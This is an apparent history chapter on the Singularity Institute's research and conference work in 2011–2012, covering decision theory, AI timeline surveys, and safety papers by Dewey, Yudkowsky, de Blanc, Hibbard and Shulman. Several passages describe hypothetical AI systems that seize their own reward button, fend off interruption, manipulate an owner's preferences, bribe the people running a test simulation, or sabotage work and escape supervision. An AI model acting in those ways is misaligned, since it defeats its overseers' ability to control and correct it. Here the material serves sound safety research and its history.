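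So you should choose as if you were determining the result everywhere the calculation takes place. If the result is "take one box", the predictor has probably reached it too and put in the million. If it is "take both", the closed box is probably empty. You therefore compare $990,000 with $11,000 and take one box. But your genes don't depend on the result of your calculation, so you can chew the gum.

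The theory also changes the answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners can get a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. A causal decision theorist betrays the other prisoner. But if both prisoners reason exactly alike, they will do the same thing, so a timeless decision theorist keeps quiet. This was of practical interest to the institute because people can copy an AI, and a copy reasons exactly as the original does.

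Causal decision theorists reply to Newcomb's problem that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that someone who takes only the closed box still leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. Yudkowsky argues that, on a large class of problems, causal decision theorists would themselves choose to imitate a timeless decision theorist if they could. This is awkward for them but not decisive, since it can be rational to make yourself irrational if somebody pays you enough.

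A more serious technical difficulty is that an agent comparing its options has to ask what would happen if its calculation gave a result it doesn't give. That is like asking what else would be different if 7 × 8 were 57. Nobody had a general method for answering such questions, and a philosophy referee would certainly have asked for one.

### Doubts about the grant

Less Wrong readers were divided about the grant. Some thought $20,000, enough to pay a remote researcher for more than 1,400 hours, was a lot for one paper. Muehlhauser replied that the paper would take many months, even for someone as skilled as Briggs, because it had to fit 200 pages of material into 20 or 30. Another reader pointed out that the American Educational Research Association also awarded up to $20,000 for a one-year project, although it asked only for an article ready to submit. A reader who knew academic philosophy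 thought one paper by Briggs would get more attention than dozens by other people.

An academic who otherwise liked the idea worried about the requirement to publish in one of ten journals, because no author can guarantee that referees will accept a paper. Someone replied that Briggs's name and affiliation were a large part of what the institute was buying. Those would have helped the paper find readers, but they would have done less to get it accepted, since leading philosophy journals usually hide the author's name from referees.

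Another reader asked what would happen if Briggs decided the theory didn't work. This was a real possibility, since Briggs had compared decision rules to voting rules in one of the two prizewinning papers and argued that no decision rule can do everything we want. Muehlhauser was not troubled, because he thought anyone who made the theory clear enough to attack properly would have done at least half of the institute's work for it.

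One commenter suggested advertising a prize for the best paper on the subject, so that the institute would not depend on a single author finishing, and proposed testing a $10,000 prize against a $10,000 grant. The objection to a prize was that the best researchers might not write a paper unless they knew they would be paid.

### What became of the theory

The paper seems never to have appeared. Briggs's CV, which covers publications up to 2015, lists work on expected utility, chance and the foundations of probability, but no paper or talk on timeless decision theory. It is unclear what went wrong, or whether the institute paid the full $20,000.

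Besides relying on Briggs, the institute had hired two full-time research fellows, Sotala and Alex Altair, by September 2012. In its 2011 plan, it had promised to hire two if donations rose enough. The institute reported that Altair was already working on a paper about timeless decision theory, which it published in 2013 as "A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems".

Later accounts mostly came from the institute's staff too. Soares and Fallenstein wrote "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" in 2014. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented a successor, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. A version of the idea first appeared in a leading philosophy journal in 2020, eight years after the grant, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares, a member of the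 institute's staff, and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Muehlhauser was right that the paper needed an academic's skills, but he probably underestimated how much it also needed someone whose job centered on the theory.

### Armstrong and Sotala on predictions of AI

Paying outsiders worked better when the job was to collect information. For a study of how people predict the arrival of AI, the institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to help search for past predictions. Sotala then analyzed the predictions with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, and they described the results on Less Wrong and in a conference paper, "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to" (2012).

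They kept 257 predictions, 95 of which gave comparable dates for human-level AI. They wanted, among other things, to test what Kevin Kelly had called the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. If so, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before the forecasters' likely deaths, with a 30-year-old expecting AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20.

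MIRI reported that they found no such bunching. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI in 16 to 25 years, whatever their age. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts, because a forecaster who doesn't know may be tempted to say twenty years, which is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when it fails. The result leaves a reader about as uncertain as Muehlhauser and Salamon had said people should be, and it does not show that AI was far off.

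The study was clearly useful to the institute, whose critics often suspected that its supporters expected AI soon because they hoped to live forever. It was also original and easy to understand, and it could be checked because the institute had the predictions in a spreadsheet.

Armstrong and Sotala had also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, which suggested that experts had no special knowledge of when AI would come. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that this result came from a mistake in constructing and reading the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake was in the analysis, not in the search that the institute had paid for, and it does not affect the finding about forecasters' lifetimes. A conference's referees had missed it, and it took almost four years for anyone to find it.

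## The AGI-11 conference in August 2011

The institute had two papers, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Yudkowsky, at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence that Google hosted at its Mountain View headquarters from August 3 to 6, 2011. Submissions were due March 1, a month before Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area, so these papers can't be credited to his management.

### A small conference at the edge of the field

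The AGI conferences began in 2008. According to AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011), they were the only major series devoted wholly to building machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. The steering committee consisted of Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and Ben Goertzel, who had proposed the "Nanny AI". A profile by Dambrot (2011) credits Goertzel with a dozen scientific books and more than 100 technical papers, but he had left university teaching for the software industry.

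Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) wrote in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that most AI researchers had spent decades on "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific tasks, because general intelligence was so difficult. A researcher who wanted a university post would have got more credit for a paper at a big general conference, such as AAAI or NIPS, than for one at a young meeting about a goal that most colleagues had set aside.

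Still, some respected people supported the series. Peter Norvig of Google, coauthor of the most cited AI textbook, helped with the local arrangements and gave opening remarks. The program committee included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had recently founded DeepMind, along with people from IBM, NASA and many universities. More than 200 people registered, the most so far, and the conference sold out.

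Anonymous reviewers judged the 103 submissions, and about half were accepted, 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones. Dewey's and Yudkowsky's were both short papers of six pages. Some of the organizers knew the institute well. Goertzel had once been its director of research, and Dewey thanks Moshe Looks, the conference chair, for helping him develop his ideas. Acceptance showed that a few researchers outside the institute thought the papers worth discussing, but it would not have impressed a skeptical computer scientist much.

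### What the institute wanted from it

In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky would attend AGI-11, hoping to make the connections he would later need to build a Friendly AI team. The work de Blanc and Rayhawk were preparing for the conference was mainly meant to add to the institute's prestige. The staff also mentioned, as a small sign of outside approval, that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another.

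AGI-11 was a sensible choice of conference because its attendees were trying to build the machines the institute feared. They already believed such machines were possible, so the institute could skip that argument and talk about safety.

The Singularity Institute had little time to present its work at AGI-11. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists Salamon and Shulman in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI, held the day before the main sessions. Salamon spoke on whether copying whole human brains into software could help people build safe AGI, and Shulman on making an AGI risk-averse as a safety measure. The workshop fitted eight talks and an introduction into 80 minutes, about nine minutes each. Nobody had refereed these talks. According to AGI-11 (2011), people who wanted to speak emailed Goertzel a title and an abstract. Dewey and Yudkowsky presented posters on the Friday evening, in a 90-minute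 session with twenty others.

### Dewey on learning what to value

Dewey became one of the first research associates that summer. In "Learning What to Value," he asks how to give a very intelligent machine a goal that nobody can write down. His answer builds on two simpler designs.

He describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing. In the formulas below, which simplify his notation, *past* is everything the agent has done and observed so far. A history, *h*, is everything it will have done and observed by the end of its life. For each action *a* that it could take now, the agent estimates how probable each history is.

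The first design is a reinforcement learner, which receives a number, called a reward, with each observation. It takes the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

Σₕ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) · *P*(*h* | *past*, *a*)

Here *r*ₖ to *r*ₘ are the rewards from the present step to the last one, and Σₕ means adding up the results for all possible histories. This is a simplified version of AIXI.

Such an agent tries only to maximize its reward. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point whenever its owner presses a button, and the owner presses it ten times a day. If the robot could hold the button down itself, it would get thousands of points a day and have no reason to clean. The owner can guard the button, but a more intelligent robot will be better at getting to it, so the robot becomes harder to use as it improves. Dewey adds that an agent that seized its rewards would stay active, collecting energy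 and space and protecting itself to make sure that nobody ever interrupted the supply.

The second design replaces the rewards with a utility function *U*, which scores the whole history by how good the world probably is, judging from that record:

Σₕ *U*(*h*) · *P*(*h* | *past*, *a*)

A robot whose *U* is higher when floors are clean gains nothing from the button. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, it would also reject changing *U* to something easier to satisfy, since the floors would stay dirty. It might still have an incentive to hang a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera. Dewey replies that the history would contain evidence of the trick, and that a properly designed *U* would then discount the camera's images. This is correct, but it depends on someone designing *U* fully and properly before switching the robot on.

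Dewey's third design, the value learner, avoids this by starting with a pool of possible utility functions. It weights each one by how probable it is that this is the right function, given the history:

Σₕ *P*₁(*h* | *past*, *a*) · Σᵤ *U*(*h*) · *P*₂(*U* | *h*)

For example, suppose a robot has to bring its owner a drink and has two functions in its pool. On the "tea" function, tea is worth 10 if it comes at once and 9 if it comes late, and coffee is worth nothing. The "coffee" function swaps the values of the two drinks. The robot is 60 percent sure that "tea" is right. If it expects to learn nothing more, bringing tea at once is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and bringing coffee at once is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The robot asks its owner instead, because it would then know which function was right and could bring the right drink late, which is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.

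The formula gives this result because *P*₂ depends on the whole history, including an answer the robot has not heard yet. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later analysis using a sandwich-delivery drone, explains that the drone must judge an action by the utility function it will have after taking it. If the drinks robot used its present weights instead, it would value tea after asking at only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, less than the 6 it could have at once, so it would never ask.

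#### What the value learner leaves unsolved

Dewey argues in a footnote that an agent that judges its actions by its future values can't deliberately make any of the functions more or less probable, as long as its probabilities obey the usual laws. It therefore can't cheat by arranging to end up with values that are easy to satisfy. The drinks robot, for example, expects that asking will leave it certain of "tea" with probability 0.6 and certain of "coffee" with probability 0.4, so its confidence in "tea" will on average be 0.6, the same as before it asked.

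However, this works only if the owner's answer reports a preference that the robot can't affect. If the robot treats whatever the owner says as settling the matter, and there is no coffee in the house, it would do better to talk the owner into asking for tea. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, cites Dewey for the idea of agents that learn their values. He works out when this kind of problem arises for some types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

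The formula's result also depends on the scale of each utility function. If "coffee" ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 10, a robot that was 98 percent sure of "tea" would still bring coffee at once, because 0.02 × 1,000 is 20 and 0.98 × 10 is 9.8. Dewey doesn't say how to put different functions on the same scale.

The biggest gap is *P*₂ itself, because programmers would have to specify what counts as evidence about human goals. An owner's spoken request is easy to interpret, but the behavior of someone who smokes while saying they want to quit is not. Dewey says that the paper is not a full design for a safe agent and that choosing the pool and the probabilities is "crucial and non-trivial". No computer could add up all possible histories, either. Dewey had shown how an agent could act sensibly while unsure of its goal, which is an advance on both simpler designs, but most of the difficulty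 of describing what people want remained.

### Yudkowsky on why the goal can't be simple

Dewey's pool is of little use unless it contains a function close to what people really value. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) explains why nobody should expect that function to be short. The paper has that title in the proceedings, but the conference's list of accepted papers uses "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which is also the title of a much longer version that the institute put online.

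Yudkowsky begins with a programming student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, and so always printed zero. The student thought the computer should have put the lines in the right order, since anyone could see what he meant. Yudkowsky says that an AI is its code, with no separate mind inside it to read the code and correct the mistakes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had written that no purely technical strategy could make AI safe, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. Yudkowsky replies that an AI would have no hidden wishes that could lead it to get around its own goals. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could tell from the code that it would try to win. But an AI also won't return its code for correction if the goals are wrong. Even an instruction to satisfy its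 programmers could fail, because the AI might find it easier to rewire their brains than to improve the code.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 to build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their goal. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with this goal might cover everything within reach in microscopic smiley faces. He imagines training an AI on pictures of a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a snowy mountain, until it accepts only the two smiles. He advises calling what it has learned "G0034" instead of "happiness", since nobody knows how closely the two match. A million such pictures might include nothing like a molecule-sized smiley face, and so might not teach the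 AI to reject one.

Leaving out a value would be as bad as defining it wrongly. The philosopher William Frankena had listed dozens of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. If programmers defined most of these exactly but forgot freedom, the AI would probably not leave freedom as it was, because the most efficient way to make people happy might be to alter them so that they no longer needed it. Deep Blue's play similarly kept changing the number of pieces on black squares, though it had no goal about that number. Yudkowsky compares a 90 percent complete set of values to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which still fails to reach the person you are calling.

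He recommends that an AI learn human values from more than examples. It should work out how human thinking produces those values, perhaps by examining brains, and then extrapolate them much as in his 2004 proposal. He gives no method for either step.

#### Hibbard's objection

The paper quotes the strongest objection to its argument, which Hibbard made in 2004. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, software will recognize human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces will certainly not fool it. He said Yudkowsky should not assume such a poor version of the idea.

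Yudkowsky's best answer concerns the order of Hibbard's steps. The simpler machines learn first, and programmers then fix their notion of happiness as the goal of the more intelligent ones. A more intelligent machine might know that some strange object was not a happy person and still make more like it, because its goal depends on the older notion. It would also search everything it could build for whatever scored highest, which is a much harder test of that notion than sorting ordinary faces. Even if the notion passed, Yudkowsky points out, the AI would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as possible.

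That answer works as an objection to a goal that someone fixes early. It is a weaker objection to an AI whose idea of what people want keeps improving as it learns, and Dewey had outlined such an AI in the same volume.

Another critic, quoted by a reader in the Less Wrong discussion *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, thought Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man. The critic asked whether anybody still believed a trivial goal would do, and said that even Hibbard had meant something complex by "happy". But Mark Waser's "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'", one of the full-length papers at AGI-11, did defend simplicity.

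Yudkowsky had argued that an AI without a human dislike of repetition would explore for a while, find the best thing to do, and then do it forever. In the same discussion, a reader objected that any efficient machine would avoid repetition while it still had something to learn, and that exploring the galaxy would keep it busy for a very long time. This is probably true of how the machine would explore, but its goal could still be repetitive, since an AI could keep inventing ways to reach new stars and then build the same smiley face at each one.

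### De Blanc on changing one's picture of the world

The staff told Karnofsky that de Blanc had submitted a paper to the conference. They did not give its title, but it was probably *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). AGI-11's list of accepted papers includes nothing by him or Rayhawk, so the reviewers turned de Blanc's paper down or he withdrew it. He did contribute to the conference indirectly through Dewey, who credits him with the idea that an agent should treat itself as part of the world and predict its own future decisions the same way it predicts anything else.

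De Blanc's paper is about the problem involving atoms that Muehlhauser later included among the institute's open questions. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. In his example, programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it can't plan until it has translated its goal into its new ontology. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

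An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because its inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this approach for much the same reason as Dewey. Programmers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes and can be manipulated.

His method is to look for a translation, φ, that gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *t* that it might correspond to:

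*U*new(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) · *U*old(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc also needs a translation from the old model to the new one. To test the pair, he takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, works out there what an action would do, and translates the result back. If the translations are good, this prediction will be close to the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair of translations with the lowest total.

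He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. The new second position corresponded to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, while the middle one was about equally likely to correspond to either. So the right-hand end is worth 1 and everywhere else 0, as you would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

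The corridor is an easy case because the agent can observe when it has reached its goal in either model. De Blanc does not solve his own example of temperature and atoms. He describes the method as improvised, says it would take too much computing for large models, and says he wants to start discussion of the problem rather than settle it. The method also matches only the structure of the two models. If two translations fit equally well, it provides no way to identify the one that preserves what the programmers cared about.

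This paper did surprisingly well without a conference. Someone noticed it on a preprint site and started a Less Wrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, on May 21. The organizers sent out their decisions two days later, according to AGI-11's *Accepted Papers* (2011). The term "ontological crisis" stayed in use, and LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological Crisis* warns that such a crisis might change an AI's goals without anybody noticing until something goes wrong. The paper's reception supports Muehlhauser's view in 2011 that work could reach the institute's own readers without peer review.

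### How people received the papers

Little evidence survives of what attendees thought of the two posters. The organizers filmed the workshops and main talks, including Salamon's and Shulman's brief appearances, but they list no recording of the poster session.

Other people at the conference were also interested in Dewey's subject. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave two talks on what ideal agents like AIXI would do if they could tamper with themselves. In one, they imagine that a trusted scientist offers you an operation that will make you perfectly happy forever but only as intelligent as a stone, and ask which kinds of agent would accept. Itamar Arel spoke in the ethics workshop on the risk that learning from rewards would produce a hostile AGI. Yudkowsky's paper seems to have been less novel, at least to his usual readers. One of them called it "mostly stuff we've heard before", though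 useful to have in one place, and another pointed out that he had already presented it at Oxford's Winter Intelligence conference.

There is no sign that the institute found members for a Friendly AI team at AGI-11. Hibbard came closest to being a recruit. He had two posters in the same session as Yudkowsky and became a research associate sixteen months later. But the two had been arguing about smiley faces since at least 2004, so the conference did not introduce them.

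Dewey's draft was already circulating in April. In *Learning What to Value*, an online discussion named after the paper, Tyler (2011) called it one of the most important papers he had recently come across on the philosophy of machine intelligence. But Dewey does not cite the methods Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 for working out an agent's goal from its behavior, which is close to what a value learner would have to do.

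The publisher of Yudkowsky's paper had counted only 21 citations of the printed version by 2024, but *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which deals with AI alignment and sentience, still cites it. Muehlhauser and Helm relied on Dewey's idea to explain why they discussed machines with utility functions rather than reinforcement learners. Within a few years researchers were writing about "the value learning problem" as a subject of its own, and LessWrong's *Value Learning* credits Dewey with suggesting the approach. But many of the people who took it up worked at the institute or close to it. Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey had also become a research fellow, so Armstrong's paper is weak evidence that Dewey had reached the people trying to build AGI.

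## Oxford's Winter Intelligence conferences in 2011 and 2012

The Future of Humanity Institute held two Winter Intelligence conferences in this period. Yudkowsky spoke at the first, in January 2011, which was about minds in general. The second, in December 2012, combined the AGI-12 conference with a new one on the risks of AGI.

### The January 2011 meeting

The first conference ran from January 14 to 17 at two Oxford colleges. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, experts and students in philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence discussed questions such as what holds a person's experiences together and how to create collective or artificial intelligence.

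A reader of the Less Wrong post *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference* quoted a summary of the talks from the conference report. Most of the talks had little to do with AI risk. Bryce Huebner argued that a group needs the right internal structure to be intelligent, and Garett Jones argued that high intelligence seems to benefit a person's society more than the person. In a session on the future of machine intelligence, the Google developer Moshe Looks described how enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence, very different from the traditional idea of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight people would need to reach safe and beneficial AI. Yudkowsky presented the argument about complex values that he later took to AGI-11. He was the only one of the eight speakers in the summary who worked for the institute.

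### What the participants expected

On January 16 the organizers handed out a questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reported 35 replies, from about 41 percent of the participants. The main question was when machines would reach human-level intelligence, meaning that they could replace people in virtually all intellectual tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. Respondents estimated the years by which the chance of this would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

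| Chance of human-level AI | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2028 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 50 percent | 2050 | 2040 to 2080 |
| 90 percent | 2150 | 2100 to 2250 |

Two people thought human-level AI would never happen. The median estimates implied a chance of between 50 and 90 percent that it would arrive by 2100, within the wide range that Muehlhauser and Salamon later defended.

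Sandberg wrote in a 2011 blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, that the survey "doesn't prove anything in particular". He and Bostrom warned that the participants had chosen to attend such a conference and that some had come in groups that probably shared views. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* adds that people who think AI will soon change the world are especially likely to go to a meeting about it. Still, the Oxford group expected AI somewhat later than people at the 2009 AGI conference had. The respondents' fields made no significant difference, but with only eight people from AI and robotics and six from philosophy, only a very large difference would have shown up.

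Many respondents thought the consequences of human-level AI could well be extremely good, or extremely bad. Yudkowsky therefore had less persuading to do in Oxford than he would have had at an ordinary AI conference.

### Looks's praise

Looks, who led Google's work on AGI, apparently told AI developers at the meeting that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. The donor Jaan Tallinn reported the remark to Karnofsky four months later in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. The published conversation is a paraphrase that both men edited, so Looks may not have used these exact words.

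The quotation, if accurate, is valuable because Looks was building the kind of system that Yudkowsky was warning about. But Looks, who chaired AGI-11 that August, was hardly a typical AI researcher. Tallinn also used the remark to make a limited point. He said that he had limited knowledge of the institute's research and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI at all. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute's staff could solve the problem, and Looks's praise doesn't show whether they could.

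### The December 2012 meeting

The second conference took place at St Anne's College from December 8 to 11. AGI-12 was its technical half. The other half, AGI-Impacts, took up the last two afternoons and was about predicting the effects of AGI and making it safe. The philosopher Vincent Müller organized the academic side of AGI-Impacts with Bostrom. *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, a later editorial by Müller (2014), reports that they accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. That is 28 percent, compared with about half at AGI-11. However, the call for papers, posted on Less Wrong as *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December, with Call for Papers*, asked for abstracts of only 400 to 800 words, so the reviewers may not have seen full papers.

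People connected with the institute wrote or cowrote at least five of the talks:

| Speaker | Talk | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Hibbard | "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" (AGI-12) | Became a research associate that month |
| Bill Hibbard | "Decision Support for Safe AI Design" (AGI-12) | As above |
| Daniel Dewey | "A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models" (AGI-12) | Research associate |
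| Carl Shulman | "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones?" (AGI-Impacts) | Paid researcher |
| Stuart Armstrong | "Predicting AI… or Failing to" (AGI-Impacts) | Drew on work with Kaj Sotala, a research fellow |

Shulman was the only one of these speakers on the institute's payroll. The program lists Dewey under the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hibbard wrote his papers before he became an associate. But Hibbard thanks Muehlhauser in both papers for helpful discussions, and in the first he relies on a preprint of Muehlhauser and Helm's Springer chapter on machine ethics, so at least one AGI researcher was building on the institute's work.

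### Hibbard on goals about the world

At AGI-11, Ring and Orseau had argued that a reinforcement learner will alter its own observations to get rewards if it can. Hibbard calls this self-delusion. His remedy, which he first published in the journal article *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to define the agent's goal in two steps. The agent first works out a model of the world from the record of its actions and observations. It then scores the states of the world in that model instead of scoring the observations themselves. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, writes the score as

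*U*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the record, *q* is the model, and *z* is one way the world might have gone according to the model. The agent scores each possibility with *u*, weights it by its probability, and adds up the results.

Suppose a robot is responsible for two rooms, knows that one is dirty, and has time to clean only one. If its goal is to *see* clean rooms, it can hang a picture of clean rooms in front of its camera and get a perfect score. If its goal is about the rooms in its model, the picture doesn't help, because the record shows that the robot hung it there. With the picture blocking its view, the robot would have to guess which room to clean and would have a 50 percent chance of success. It therefore has a reason to leave the camera alone, since a clear view would let it be sure of choosing the dirty room.

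Dewey had said that such tricks would not satisfy a properly designed goal, and Hibbard adds a way to design one. He points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with a finished model has no incentive to keep looking, because it can work out everything without a camera. His approach also has a difficulty that de Blanc would have recognized. The programmers have to describe a clean room before they know what the agent's model will contain, and the agent then has to match their description to something in that model.

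#### Finding the model

Hibbard proves that his agent could find its model in a finite number of steps, whereas AIXI's calculations can never be completed. The agent looks for the program *q* that maximizes *P*(*h* | *q*) · 4^(−length of *q* in bits), which favors short programs that make the record *h* likely. One such program is a table listing every observation in order. It reproduces the record with certainty, so if it is *n* bits long, it scores 4^(−*n*). Any longer program scores less even if it fits perfectly, so the agent needs to check only the programs of up to *n* bits.

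The proof is neat, but it has no practical use as it stands. A table of just 300 bits would require checking more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Hibbard says someone still needs to find a version that real computers could run.

#### Learning what people want

An agent needs goals as well as an accurate model of the world. Hibbard accepts Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that people can't write down their own values, and he suggests that an AI learn them statistically. Translation software had improved by learning from large samples of real language instead of following linguists' rules. But only a powerful AI could learn human values, and it would be unsafe until it had. Hibbard therefore divides the job between two agents.

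The first agent only watches people and reports its model. It makes no predictions about the effects of its report, and the report can't change the record it has to explain, so Hibbard concludes that it has no reason to do anything except report accurately. The record also has to show how the world responds to an AI's actions. Because the first agent isn't allowed to act, Hibbard has many other AIs act in its place and talk to people. He requires these AIs to be safe and as intelligent as people, which is a large assumption because nobody knew how to build one.

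The second agent acts in the world. In Hibbard's design, it judges a possible future by simulating each person alive when it started, as they were then, and having them rate that future from 0 to 1 after exploring it for a short time. If the agent used the ratings people would give in that future, it would have a reason to alter them until they were easy to please. If it counted people who weren't alive at the start, it could create new ones who liked everything. Raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount, so the agent would give priority to the people who were worst off.

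This directly answers Muehlhauser and Helm's worry that a machine might find it easier to change desires than to satisfy them, but it also fixes everybody's values at one date, much like the machine with the values of 1800. Hibbard thinks the agent should update them periodically. He admits that this could be risky and that existing proofs that an agent would keep its goals don't cover such updates.

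He also says he can't prove the second agent safe in general, but he argues that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to zero. The argument depends on how accurate the simulated people are and how much they notice. The agent would search an enormous range of futures for high ratings, and it might find one that seems wonderful on a short visit but is terrible in some way the visitor misses. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's earlier proposal about smiles.

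### Testing an AI in a simulation

Hibbard's other paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, uses the observation-only agent for a more modest purpose. Hibbard proposes that designers try out an AI inside the learned model before they let it act in the world. They would run many simulations and explore the results in a viewer like Google Earth, zooming in on places and moving forward and backward in time. Hibbard had already helped build a system of this kind for weather forecasts.

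The simulations would show the future the AI expects to bring about, so its designers could see how it interprets its goal. If the designers had told it to produce smiles and it planned to cover the planet in smiley faces, they would find out before switching it on. The simulations would not have to predict the future correctly to show this.

An AI that realized it was in a simulation might try to bribe the people running it by offering to work for them in the real world if they raised its score in the simulated one. Hibbard proposes giving the AI no goals beyond the end of the simulation and letting nobody look at the results until then, so that the AI has nothing left to gain by the time anybody reads its offer. He doesn't claim that this solves the problem, and he thinks the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to connect the system to the real world for their own benefit.

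The proposal resembles Karnofsky's tool and has the same weakness, since a person looking at a map of an entire simulated planet could easily miss the detail that mattered. But it would at least let designers reject a goal that led to an obviously bad outcome, without first working out what people value.

### Dewey's theorem

Dewey (2012) turned from learning values to decision theory in *A representation theorem for decisions about causal models*. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules chooses as if following a particular formula. In the best-known example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person with consistent preferences among gambles acts as if maximizing the average value of some utility function. Hibbard wrote a note in October 2012 on how Dewey's theorem relates to theirs, and he lists it on his web page, *The Reductionist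 Apocalypse*.

A causal model describes what would happen if somebody changed one thing. A barometer falls before a storm, for instance, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm. Someone can tell this from a causal model, but not from knowing only that the two go together. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont later proved a different theorem, which says that if a person's preferences among possible interventions obey certain rules, an observer can work out the person's causal beliefs from those preferences.

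This work was closer to the institute's open problems than most of its publications that year, because timeless decision theory still needed a method for working out what would happen if an agent acted differently.

### Shulman on untrustworthy emulations

At AGI-11, Salamon had discussed whether brain emulations, or uploads, could help people build safe AGI. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered what to do if the first emulations are untrustworthy.

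Ideally, the first widely used emulations would be stable, humane and loyal to the human population. But researchers might learn to make useful emulations before faithful ones. Shulman imagined early emulations as something like brain-damaged amnesiacs whose makers had gradually altered them to work better. A company or government that waited for better ones could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't, and the longer the wait, the more likely somebody would be to use the untrustworthy ones.

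Shulman suggested using the untrustworthy emulations, under human supervision, to shorten the wait. With hardware that ran them a hundred times as fast as people, trustworthy emulations could do ten years of research in about five weeks. Untrustworthy ones would take longer, because people would have to check their work for sabotage and keep them from escaping. If people had to do 5 percent of the work, their part would take six months and the emulations' part about five weeks, or around seven months in total. The project would lose most of the extra speed but still finish more than nine years sooner than it would at human speed.

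Shulman argued that the gains could be large even with supervision. This seems right if checking research is much easier than doing it. But the emulations would be helping to design their own successors, where a small, deliberate flaw could do the most harm and be the hardest to find. The institute's researchers had generally doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Shulman's proposal is more plausible because his emulations would be fast but not necessarily smarter than their supervisors.

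The talk survives on video, but the paper is not among the nine in the special journal issue that came out of AGI-Impacts.

### The institute's prize

The Singularity Institute sponsored a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI from either half of the meeting. It named the prize after Alan Turing, who had predicted that machines would eventually take control. The institute announced that month that Hibbard had won with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors".

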